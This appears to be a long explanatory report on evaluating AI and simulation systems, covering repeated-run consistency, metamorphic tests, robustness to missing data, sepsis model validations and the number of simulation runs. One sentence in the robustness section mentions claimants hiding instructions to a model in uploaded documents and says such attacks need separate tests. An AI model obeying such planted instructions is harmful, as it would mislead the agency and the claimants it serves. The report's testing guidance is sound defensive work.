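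The score is also too high when testers do only a few runs. In five runs, System B would succeed every time on about a third of its tasks by luck, and those tasks would score 1. Its average score would be about 0.49 instead of 0.36. A system that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. With k runs per task, testers can correct the score by multiplying it by k, subtracting 1, and dividing by k − 1. For System B, (5 × 0.488 − 1) / 4 = 0.36.

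### How many runs are enough

The right number of runs depends on what the agency wants to know. To estimate how often answers change across all claims, it can run many claims twice each. To find out whether one claim has a stable answer, it needs to run that claim many times. The table gives the chance that every run produces the same answer, for claims that the system flags in 60%, 90% or 99% of runs.

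| Number of runs | Flagged in 60% of runs | Flagged in 90% | Flagged in 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 82% | 98% |
| 3 | 28% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 9% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 90% |

Three matching answers are therefore weak evidence that a claim is stable, because a claim that the system flags in 60% of runs would produce them more than a quarter of the time. Pinhanez and colleagues require nine matching answers out of ten, which they equate with an answer that is right 99% of the time. Such an answer would nearly always pass, but a claim that the system flags in 90% of runs would also pass 74% of the time.

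The meaning of an agreement figure also depends on how many runs are compared. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents judged whether simulated data showed that investment returns were predictable. When three recent models were each run three times on the same data, all three of a model's runs reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the data. For the same results, the study also reports a 12% to 20% chance that two runs disagree. When three runs give two different answers to a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the share of pairs that disagree is two-thirds of the share of cases without a unanimous answer. Each percentage for three runs was based on only 20 datasets, so an observed 80% is compatible with a true value from about 58% to 92%.

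If the agency runs 100 different claims twice and no answer changes, it can only rule out rates of change above about 3% by the usual 95% standard. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.97 to the power 100, or just under 5%. More generally, after n independent trials without a disagreement, the true rate could still be about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A 3% rate matches the 97% agreement in the earlier example, where 15 of the 50 flags disappeared. The agency would need 300 trials to bring the limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

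The trials have to be independent. Running ten claims ten times each provides less information about the month's claims than running 100 different ones. If some answers change, the estimate also has a margin of error. The 4 changed labels among 510 contracts that Tang and Zheng cite for Jev are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2%.

Testers sometimes keep adding runs until the average seems to settle. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* shows how this can go wrong through a mistake its own audit uncovered. The rule was to find the smallest number of runs after which the running average stayed close to the final average. Every test eventually passes, because at the last run the rule compares the final average with itself. Comparing the average with the average of a second, separate batch of runs would avoid this problem.

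A single run can also give a misleading summary of a whole study. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), the kappa for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0.363 to 0.468 over ten runs of the same configuration. Researchers who ran it once could have reported either "fair" or "moderate" agreement.

### Scores and free text

When the output is a score, the basic measure is the standard deviation across runs. Suppose the agency asks a language model to score the part-time worker's claim, and her scores average 83 with a standard deviation of 6. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of single runs will fall below the threshold of 80. The standard deviation of an average of N runs is the single-run standard deviation divided by the square root of N. Averaging nine runs reduces it to 2 points and the chance of a score below 80 to about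 7%. With 36 runs, the chance is about 0.1%.

*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) checked this pattern with 5,000 runs on one image of a lecture board, and the variation shrank roughly as the formula predicts. The researchers chose 50 runs per image because further runs made little visible difference. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but an agency with a threshold should choose the number of runs based on how close its cases are to that threshold. An average of 50 runs is also steadier than a single run, so if caseworkers will see only one score per claim, the relevant figure is still 6 points.

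Another approach divides the variation in scores into differences between cases and noise between runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) does this for the number of brands that language models name when people ask for recommendations. In its main analysis, 83.8% of the variance came from differences between combinations of model and question, and 16.2% was noise. This gives a reliability coefficient, G, for the average of n runs:

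G = 0.838 / (0.838 + 0.162/n)

G is 0.84 for one run and 0.96 for five, but the study rightly does not recommend a number of runs from these data, because G depends on how much the cases differ. One subset reached a high G after two runs mainly because it compared a model that named many brands with two that named almost none. Similarly, a test set of claims that mostly score either 5 or 95 would produce a high G for the agency, even if claims near 80 often crossed the threshold from one run to the next.

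Free text is harder to compare. Requiring identical wording is too strict because it would count the 80 largely equivalent descriptions of Richard Feynman as different answers. Siebers and Frantz instead represented each text as a list of numbers and used cosine similarity to measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. They had DeepSeek answer 44 questions about a research paper eight times, each time in a fresh session, and compared all 28 pairs of runs. The average similarity was 0.92 for the one factual question, 0.75 for questions that asked for a description, and 0.55 for questions that asked for an explanation.

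Siebers and Frantz warn that cosine similarity measures only whether texts cover the same topics. Two letters that agree on everything except whether the claimant's son lives with her might get a high score, although that difference could decide the claim. For decisions, it is safer to extract the facts and recommended action from each text and compare these using the statistics for labels. Large differences in wording between runs are still worth a caseworker's attention, because Siebers and Frantz suggest they may show that the source document is vague or incomplete.

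### A test of 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied outcome consistency and 11 other measures to agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

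Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They were better at choosing the same kinds of actions than at doing them in the same order. For example, a benefits agent might look up earnings, check the household and flag the claim in one run, then swap the first two steps in the next. The mix of actions would be identical, but the score for order would be one-third, because two of the three positions changed. Costs varied too, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

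The researchers also measured robustness, predictability and safety. Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but some did much worse when the instructions were worded differently. In recent models, stated confidence was closer to the actual success rate. But on GAIA, models had not become noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail, and some of the newest were worse. The most recent leading models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

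These results come from only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Their formula for outcome consistency also doesn't correct for the small number of runs, so the true values are probably lower than the published ones. An earlier preprint misstated how to calculate this measure, so the corrected version from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is the better source.

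### A test of 13 decision models

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, ran 13 decision models three times each in October 2026. The test set was 1,273 US medical exam questions with four options. At the price they paid for Jev, all three runs cost about ten cents. The share of questions with the same answer in all three runs ranged from 92.30% to 100%. Five of the models show how little this has to do with accuracy:

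| Model | Accuracy in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 89.08%, 89.08%, 89.08% | 100% |
| Jev | 88.30%, 87.98%, 88.14% | 98.11% |
| Solar Decide | 82.64%, 82.33%, 82.80% | 92.30% |
| Clef Flash | 73.68%, 73.68%, 73.68% | 100% |
| Drex | 73.53%, 73.13%, 73.13% | 97.88% |

Solar Decide's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but its answers changed on 98 questions. Clef Flash never changed an answer, although more than a quarter of its answers were wrong. Raw agreement is less misleading here than for the agency's flags, because chance agreement is only about 25% if the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over four options. Jev's 98.6% agreement between its two least similar runs would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.98.

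Drex's results look less like random variation. The published figures imply that its second and third runs gave identical answers to every question, while the first run differed on 27 questions. A change in the service between the first and second runs would explain this better than random draws. Freyer and colleagues mention unreported updates as a possible cause of differences between runs, though they don't discuss this case.

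For some models, the probabilities were less stable than the answers. Jev gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability in all three runs on only 45% of questions, although the average change between two runs was only about 0.015. Solar Decide Flash never returned the same four probabilities for a question in all three runs. Freyer and colleagues point out that this matters if a hospital accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a person. The same answer could have a probability of 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in another, so whether anyone reviewed it would depend on the run. An agency with such a rule should count how many cases cross the threshold between runs, as well as how many answers change.

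Four models, including Luna Decisions and Clef Flash, repeated every valid answer and every probability exactly. By the rule of three, the true rate of changed answers on similar questions is probably below about 0.2%. The models' calculations may be exactly repeatable, or a service may have returned stored answers. The outputs alone don't show which, but three of the four are open models, so an agency could run them on its own computers to check.

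Freyer and colleagues repeated failed requests up to ten times and kept the first valid answer, whether it was right or wrong. This raised the accuracy of GLM-5, one of the language models they tested for comparison, from 89.71% to 94.97%, so a hospital that didn't retry failed requests would have had a noticeably less accurate system. They ran each language model only once, so their results can't show whether decision models are more repeatable than language models. Exam questions list the correct answer among the options and supply enough information to choose it, but patient records and benefit claims often don't, so answers to those cases may be less stable.

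## Robustness to changed wording, faulty data and new populations

Repeating a run shows how much an answer varies when the input and working conditions stay the same, but in everyday use they rarely do. Claimants describe the same household in different words, employers send earnings reports late, and an agency may use a model trained on one city's claims in another city.

How a system should respond depends on what changed. New wording, a different order of options or another date format should not change the answer. A missing field or a failed database query removes information, so the system may need to give a less certain answer, or none. A model can become less accurate when it is used in a new city or under a new rule, even when every form is complete and clear. Testers can detect this only by checking outcomes in the new setting. Deliberate attacks, such as a claimant hiding instructions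 to the model in an uploaded document, need separate tests, because an attacker keeps trying new wording until something works.

### Testing without a correct answer

Nobody knows what risk score the part-time worker's claim should get, so testers can't say whether her score of 83 is right. They can still check how the score responds to a change whose effect they know. In metamorphic testing, they alter an input, run both versions and compare the outputs. A metamorphic relation specifies how the inputs differ and how the outputs should compare. A pair whose outputs break this relation counts as a violation, and the failure rate is the share of pairs that are violations.

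Her form lists three monthly expenses: $700 for rent, $250 for childcare and $60 for bus fares. If the testers move the bus fares to the top, the score should stay at 83 because her circumstances haven't changed. If it drops to 78, she would get her money on time only because she listed her expenses in a different order. The testers can detect this defect without knowing whether her claim is correct.

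Next the testers double her declared earnings from $900 to $1,800 and leave her employer's report at $900. The two records no longer agree, so the score should change. If it is still exactly 83, the model may be ignoring the declared figure. The testers should compare scores rather than flags, because a rise from 83 to 95 leaves the flag in place. When they are sure whether a change should raise or lower the score, they can test that too. For example, halving her declared earnings makes it look as if she is hiding income, so the score should not fall.

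Tests that require the score to change matter because a useless system can pass all the others. Suppose a broken system gives every claim a score of 10. The score stays the same when a claim is reordered, reworded, given new date formats or run again. The system is also 98% accurate, because only 20 claims in 1,000 are wrong and it flags none. It fails a test that doubles the earnings in a claim, because the score should change and doesn't.

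| System | Same score after reordering the expenses | Different score after doubling the earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every claim a 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random | 1% | 99% |
| Uses the form sensibly | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

If a system's answers vary between identical runs, the testers also need to measure that variation as a baseline. Suppose 30 results in 1,000 change when they rerun the same claims, and 50 change when they reword the claims. The rewording then accounts for only about 20 of the 50 changes.

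### Wording and order in language models

The largest experiment of this kind on language models covered 549,548 groups of related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 relations to GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2, on tasks such as question answering and judging the sentiment of a text. The models violated a relation in 18% of groups on average. Violation rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, with a median of 15%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%.

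These rates overstate the problem, because some changes that look harmless alter the meaning. "My son lives with me" and "my son is staying with me" are worded similarly, but the second could describe a two-week visit. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview by a member of the same research group, a manual check of 937 violations found that about 62% were real faults. If that share holds for all violations, the true failure rate is nearer 11%. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The wide variation in rates between relations probably matters more to an agency, because an average over 36 kinds of change reveals little about the two or three that occur on its own forms.

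Finding a fault is also easier than fixing it. In ordinary software, a failing test usually leads to the faulty code, but here the cause may lie in billions of internal numbers that the agency can't edit. The agency can reword its prompt, filter the outputs, or ask claimants to tick "child lives here full time" instead of describing the household. Any of these changes may alter other answers, so the testers have to rerun the whole set of tests.

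Somebody also has to decide which differences should not matter. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, put the requirement for equivalent inputs as a formula:

E[H(C, P)] ≈ E[H(C′, P′)]

Here C is the background the model receives, P is the question, C′ and P′ are versions with the same meaning, H is the information content of the answer, and E is its expected value. In one example, a user asks which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI and ends with either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". The recommendations should be similar. Other personal details should change the answer, such as a pregnancy when the user asks for medical advice. A benefits agency has to make the same distinction, because a pregnancy may change what a claimant is owed, but her gender alone should not. The entitlement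 rules determine which details matter, and testers have to write their relations to match those rules.

If H measures only how much information an answer contains, the formula is too weak for decisions, because a letter that grants a claim and a letter that refuses it can contain the same amount of information. As with repeated runs, comparing facts and recommended actions is safer.

Prabhune and colleagues used their idea to train a small model, Llama-3 1B, and report that its answers varied less afterwards. They rewarded it for helpfulness as well as stability, which seems wise. A model rewarded only for stability could earn a high reward by giving everyone the same empty answer, like the system that scores every claim 10.

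Order effects need their own test because accuracy can stay the same even when changing the order of the options changes the answers. Suppose a language model has to choose between "pay" and "investigate". It decides 80% of claims on the evidence and gets them right. On the other 20% it picks whichever option comes first, and half of those claims deserve payment. The model is right on 90% of claims whichever option is listed first, but switching the order reverses the answer for every claimant in that 20%. The agency can detect this by submitting each claim in both orders and counting the answers that change. Three options have six possible orders, which is still few enough to test. The same check applies to decision models.

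### Missing fields and failed tools

When information is missing, the original answer is no longer the obvious standard. Pan and colleagues ask whether a system's performance degrades smoothly or collapses. They also consider it reliable behavior for a system to recognize that its reasoning lacks support and pass the case to a person. An agency should therefore record both how often the system declines to answer and how accurate it is on the cases it answers. Otherwise, a system that guesses would look more useful than one that declines to answer.

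To run the test, the agency can take old claims with complete records and known outcomes, delete the employer's report from a copy of each, and compare the results. The software has to fill the gap with something. If it uses zero, the employer will appear to have paid the woman nothing, contradicting the $900 she declared, and her score may rise. If it copies her declared figure, the two records will agree however much she earned. Similarly, an agent whose database query times out may receive an empty result and treat it as proof that the claimant has no earnings. Testers can make the query fail on purpose and see whether the agent tries again, reports the failure or carries on.

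The 15 agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped with failing tools, but this may be due as much to the software around the models as to the models themselves. Tan and colleagues, cited by Pan and colleagues, injected faults into agents' web connections and found that reliability depended on how developers had built that software.

Introducing faults deliberately saves testing time, because a random sample of claims may contain hardly any timeouts. However, the failure rate in service also depends on how often the fault occurs. If an agent mishandles 40% of timeouts and a timeout occurs on 1% of claims, timeouts will cause it to mishandle about 4 of the agency's 1,000 monthly claims.

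Hospitals have to decide how to handle missing data when they use the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In their test, a missing oxygen entry was treated as "room air", meaning that the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. That is sensible if nurses record oxygen only when they give it, but wrong for a patient on oxygen whose nurse forgot to record it.

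A missing blood test caused a larger problem. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour if there is no complete blood count, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this advice at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count, who made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases.

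Excluding these patients affects how to read the accuracy figures. At the University of Michigan, where 30.1% of sepsis cases were excluded, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, it caught about 42% of all cases (0.699 × 0.60). The lower figure is somewhat harsh, because a prediction has little time to help someone who is septic within an hour of arrival. But a hospital using the model at this threshold would get advance warning for fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients.

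Deleting fields at random is a poor test, as the variation between hospitals also shows. Health systems differ in how quickly they can draw and analyze blood, so missing results follow local routines. In benefit claims, the employer's report will be missing mainly for self-employed people. Testers should copy the pattern of gaps in real files, because a system that handles randomly missing fields well may still consistently fail one group of claimants.

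### When the cases change

A test result is an average over the cases in the test. Suppose the agency's model is right on 95% of employees' claims and 70% of self-employed people's claims. If one claimant in ten is self-employed, its overall accuracy is 92.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%). If a recession raises that share to four in ten, accuracy falls to 85%, even though the model is the same. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases it is later used on.

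The agency could have predicted this drop, because it knew the accuracy for each group. A change in what counts as the right answer, which researchers call concept drift, is harder to foresee. If childcare by relatives stops counting as an expense, a form that was correct last year is wrong this year, and accuracy figures from before the change no longer apply to either group.

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, and random scores would give 0.5.

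Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts during 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

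Part of the drop to 0.63, often described as a model's failure in a new population, came from a change in how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to those of the US health authorities, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Because the hospital and the definition changed together, the drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

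A comparison within one study gives better evidence that the population matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65. In one of the three, by Lyons and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network.

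The model's behavior also changed over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That could explain the higher share, but it can't explain why total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct.

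### The second sepsis model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital system can train it further on its own patients. All four systems in the 2026 validation had done so. Across 227,091 hospital visits, version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same data. The sites still differed a great deal:

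| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of patients who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The thresholds differ partly because local training produced four somewhat different models, so a threshold from one hospital may be of little use at another. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were not the most likely to be correct, because sepsis was rarest there and false alarms made up a larger share of alerts. Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed individual scores within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case.

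Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and evaluated the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. This 0.09 difference is almost as large as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst sites in the four-system study. A hospital comparing two published figures should therefore check whether the definitions match before it attributes a difference to the patients or the model.

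The mix of patients can change the AUROC even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and a model can probably rank most of them below a seriously ill patient fairly easily. A hospital that used the same model only on admitted patients would see a much lower AUROC, even if every patient kept the same score.

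### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which test evidence holds. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, an envelope and evidence. They include the intended users, the range of inputs, the tools and the expected changes in the envelope. For the benefits agency, it might look like this:

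| Part of the system | Conditions in the test | Change that calls for a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Employees in one city | The agency adds self-employed claimants |
| Input | Online forms with an employer's report | Staff start scanning paper forms |
| Model and prompt | One dated version and one fixed prompt | The provider updates the model, or staff reword the prompt |
| Tools | Earnings database with its current field names | The database owner renames a field |
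| Rule | A score above 80 stops the payment | The agency lowers the threshold to 75 |

The evidence can't be relied on after such a change because it describes the earlier version of the system. Adding one sentence to a prompt changes the model's input for every claim, so earlier failure rates may no longer apply. The change may have no effect, but the agency can't know that without a new test. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change and retesting the parts it affects. If the agency renamed a database field, for instance, it would need to retest the earnings lookup but probably not the paraphrases. If it replaced the model, it would need to retest almost everything.

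Retesting takes much less work if the agency keeps a fixed set of original and altered claims and reruns it after each change. The agency should also run the set on a schedule, in case the provider of a hosted model changes it without notice.

Changes in the claimants won't show up in a fixed set, so the agency also has to watch its live cases. If the system normally flags 50 claims in 1,000, the monthly figure will usually fall between about 36 and 64 by chance alone. The agency should investigate a month with 80 flags. The cause could be a wave of incorrect claims, a broken data feed or a new kind of claimant. A steady count is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the system can flag 50 claims every month while a growing share of them are the wrong ones.

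In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for planning such evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and public comments closed on October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The benefits agency might begin with the objective that no one should lose a payment because of how a claim is worded. It would then build pairs of claims that differ only in wording, run them through the system, and ask what the failure rate means for claimants who write poorly.

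The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, approves of this because organizations tend to turn such lists into paperwork. But the flexibility also means that an agency can set itself an easy objective, follow all four stages and learn very little. Marks would ask of any evaluation, among other things, what it left untested. That question is a partial safeguard if somebody outside the project asks it.

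### Whether laboratory scores carry over

Good robustness scores in the laboratory may not predict reliability in use. According to Marks, the draft itself warns that optimizing a system for a benchmark may reveal little about its performance in the real world. In an experiment funded by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, a Stanford team tested more than 500 image-recognition models, which identified animal species, cancer in medical images and types of land use. The team compared five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of unfamiliar data, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering.

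Almost every change in training improved only one measure. Adding edited copies of the training images, for example, helped with slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the recognition of unfamiliar data. CSET infers that qualities nobody measured, including performance in the real world, might not improve either. The main exception was pretraining, in which developers train a model on a broad, loosely related task and then adapt it. Pretraining raised a combined score by more than 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

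The experiment is some years old, and developers now pretrain almost all language models, so the exception applies to many of the systems an agency might buy. It probably doesn't apply to a small risk model trained only on old claims. The team also didn't track any system after deployment. The results show that one laboratory score often fails to predict another, which makes the objection plausible but doesn't prove it.

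The sepsis models are a more direct test, and the results were mixed. Epic's figures for version 1 were well above what independent researchers found. For version 2, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four-system validation found 0.82 to 0.92. The version 2 figures probably held up better because the hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, and because Epic and the researchers used the same definition of sepsis. Even so, a hospital could not have worked out its threshold or its number of false alarms from Epic's figures.

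The objection also applies more to passing a test than to failing one. If reordering a claimant's expenses changes her result in the laboratory, the same can happen in the office, whereas an unchanged result rules out only one fault among many. The agency still needs evidence from its own cases, which it can collect before anyone loses a payment. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 for more than five months without showing the scores to clinicians. The agency could likewise score live claims without sending letters, and have investigators check a sample that includes unflagged claims. The sample would have to be large. If 20 in every 1,000 claims are wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain about four wrong claims, far too few to show how many the system misses.

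## Repeated runs of simulation models, and what they leave untested

If the benefits agency lowers its threshold from 80 to 75, more claimants will get letters and call the helpline. The agency can't measure the new queue yet because the lower threshold isn't in use. It can simulate the helpline repeatedly, but this shows only how much the result depends on chance. Repeated runs won't reveal a coding mistake, a wrong input or a poor design, because these affect every run.

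### One run is one draw

A stochastic simulation uses random numbers to represent chance events. Suppose one adviser at a time answers a helpline, day and night. On average, a call comes in every 12.5 minutes and lasts 10 minutes. For each call, the software randomly draws the time since the previous call and the length of the conversation. If the adviser is still busy, the caller waits, and the software records how long. One run covers a month, or about 3,500 calls, and produces one result, the mean wait for that month.

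Ten runs of the same helpline simulation, each with a different random seed, might give mean waits of 43, 31, 48, 36, 54, 39, 28, 45, 34 and 42 minutes, with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. Each result is one draw from the distribution of results the simulation can produce. A manager who ran it only once might have seen 28 minutes and left the staffing alone, or seen 54 and hired a second adviser.

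The spread also matters for planning because luck affects real months too. An agency that can cope with a 40-minute wait should still ask what it would do in a month when the wait is 54 minutes.

### Choosing the number of runs

The average of several runs has a margin of error of t s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the results, n is the number of runs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. The agency decides how large an error it can accept as a share e of the mean m. Setting t s/√n equal to e m and solving for n gives the number of runs:

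n = (t s / (e m))²

With ten pilot runs and 95% confidence, t is 2.262. A 10% tolerance on a mean of 40 minutes is 4 minutes:

n = (2.262 × 8 / (0.1 × 40))² = 4.524² ≈ 20.5

The agency therefore needs about 21 runs, or 11 more than it has. A 5% tolerance would require 82 runs, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number needed.

These figures depend heavily on s, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 14.6 minutes, and at 14.6 the agency would need more than 50 runs. It should recalculate s after the 21 runs and do more runs if necessary.

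The Texas Department of Transportation uses a calculation with the same terms to decide how many times to run its traffic simulations. *Number of Simulation Runs* sets a general minimum of 10 runs and a cap of 25 per project. If the calculated number is unreasonably high, analysts first check whether an unusual run has distorted it, and then apply the cap. The helpline's 21 runs fall within these limits, but 82 would exceed the cap. With 25 runs and the same standard deviation, the margin of error would be about 3.3 minutes, or 8% of the mean. The cap saves work, but an analyst who stops there should report the 8% margin rather than the project's 5% target. Analysts should not discard a run merely because it is unusual, since it may reveal a software fault or represent a bad month that could really happen.

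What counts as a separate draw depends on the simulation. TreeAge's *Are My Simulation Means Stable?*, a help page for medical decision software, uses an example with 10,000 simulated patients per treatment strategy and suggests comparing ten such runs with ten runs of 20,000. If the patients don't affect each other, each is a separate draw, and doubling their number cuts the random error by about 29%. Callers in a queue do affect each other, since one long conversation delays everyone behind it. The 3,500 calls in a month contain much less information than 3,500 independent observations, so it is safer to treat each whole run as one draw.

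An agency that compares two policies can often save runs by using the same seeds for both. If X and Y are the mean waits under two telephone scripts, the variance of their difference is:

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

Suppose the result for each script has a standard deviation of 8 minutes. With unrelated seeds, the covariance is zero and the difference has a variance of 128. With shared seeds, the simulated callers arrive at the same moments under both scripts, so a busy month affects both results. If the correlation between the results is 0.8, the variance falls to 25.6, and the agency needs only a fifth as many runs. In epidemic simulations, the reduction is often small. Once an infection occurs under only one policy, the two runs use all later random numbers for different events, and they soon differ as much as if they had separate seeds.

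### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

With 400 runs, the standard deviation of the helpline's average would be only 0.4 minutes. The average could still be badly wrong. For a queue this simple, a formula gives the long-run mean wait without any simulation:

mean wait = call length × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the call length divided by the time between calls, which is the share of time the adviser is busy. Calls of 10 minutes arriving every 12.5 minutes give a u of 0.8 and a mean wait of 40 minutes. If calls really last 11 minutes, u is 0.88 and the mean wait is 81 minutes. All 400 runs would use the wrong call length, so their close agreement would not reveal the error.

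Uncertainty about the right input values is called parameter uncertainty. To find out how much it matters, analysts use sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs over plausible ranges and recording how the output responds. In its simplest form, they change one input at a time:

| Input changed | Low end | Original value | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call length | 9 minutes: wait of 23 | 10 minutes: wait of 40 | 11 minutes: wait of 81 |
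| Time between calls | 12 minutes: wait of 50 | 12.5 minutes: wait of 40 | 13 minutes: wait of 33 |

If these ranges are realistic, the agency would learn more from timing its calls accurately than from another thousand runs.

Structural error is a mistake in a model's design. Every simulated caller waits until the adviser is free, but real people hang up, and some call back later. No value of call length or arrival rate represents this, so a sensitivity analysis of those two inputs can't reveal the error. To detect it, the agency would need an alternative model in which callers can hang up, or outside data such as its telephone records.

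Engineers check such a model through verification and validation. Verification establishes that the code does what its design specifies. The formula provides a test here, because an average of 55 minutes over hundreds of runs with the original inputs would point to a bug. Validation establishes that the model matches the world well enough for its purpose. The helpline code could pass verification and still fail validation, because real callers hang up. The University of Leeds' *Validation And Verification* calls a match between output and the real system the gold standard for validation, but adds that checks of the concept, the code and the experimental design become more important as models grow more complex.

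### The CovidSim dispute

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, which used a simulation of individuals in households, schools and workplaces to predict the course of COVID-19. According to the University of Cambridge, the simulation suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the country took no measures, and people have cited it as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed.

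The group had adapted the program from an influenza simulation and did not publish the code at first. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes Ferguson describing the code as "all in my head, completely undocumented". Outsiders eventually saw a recreation called CovidSim. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* explains that Imperial built it with Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative, and did not release the original.

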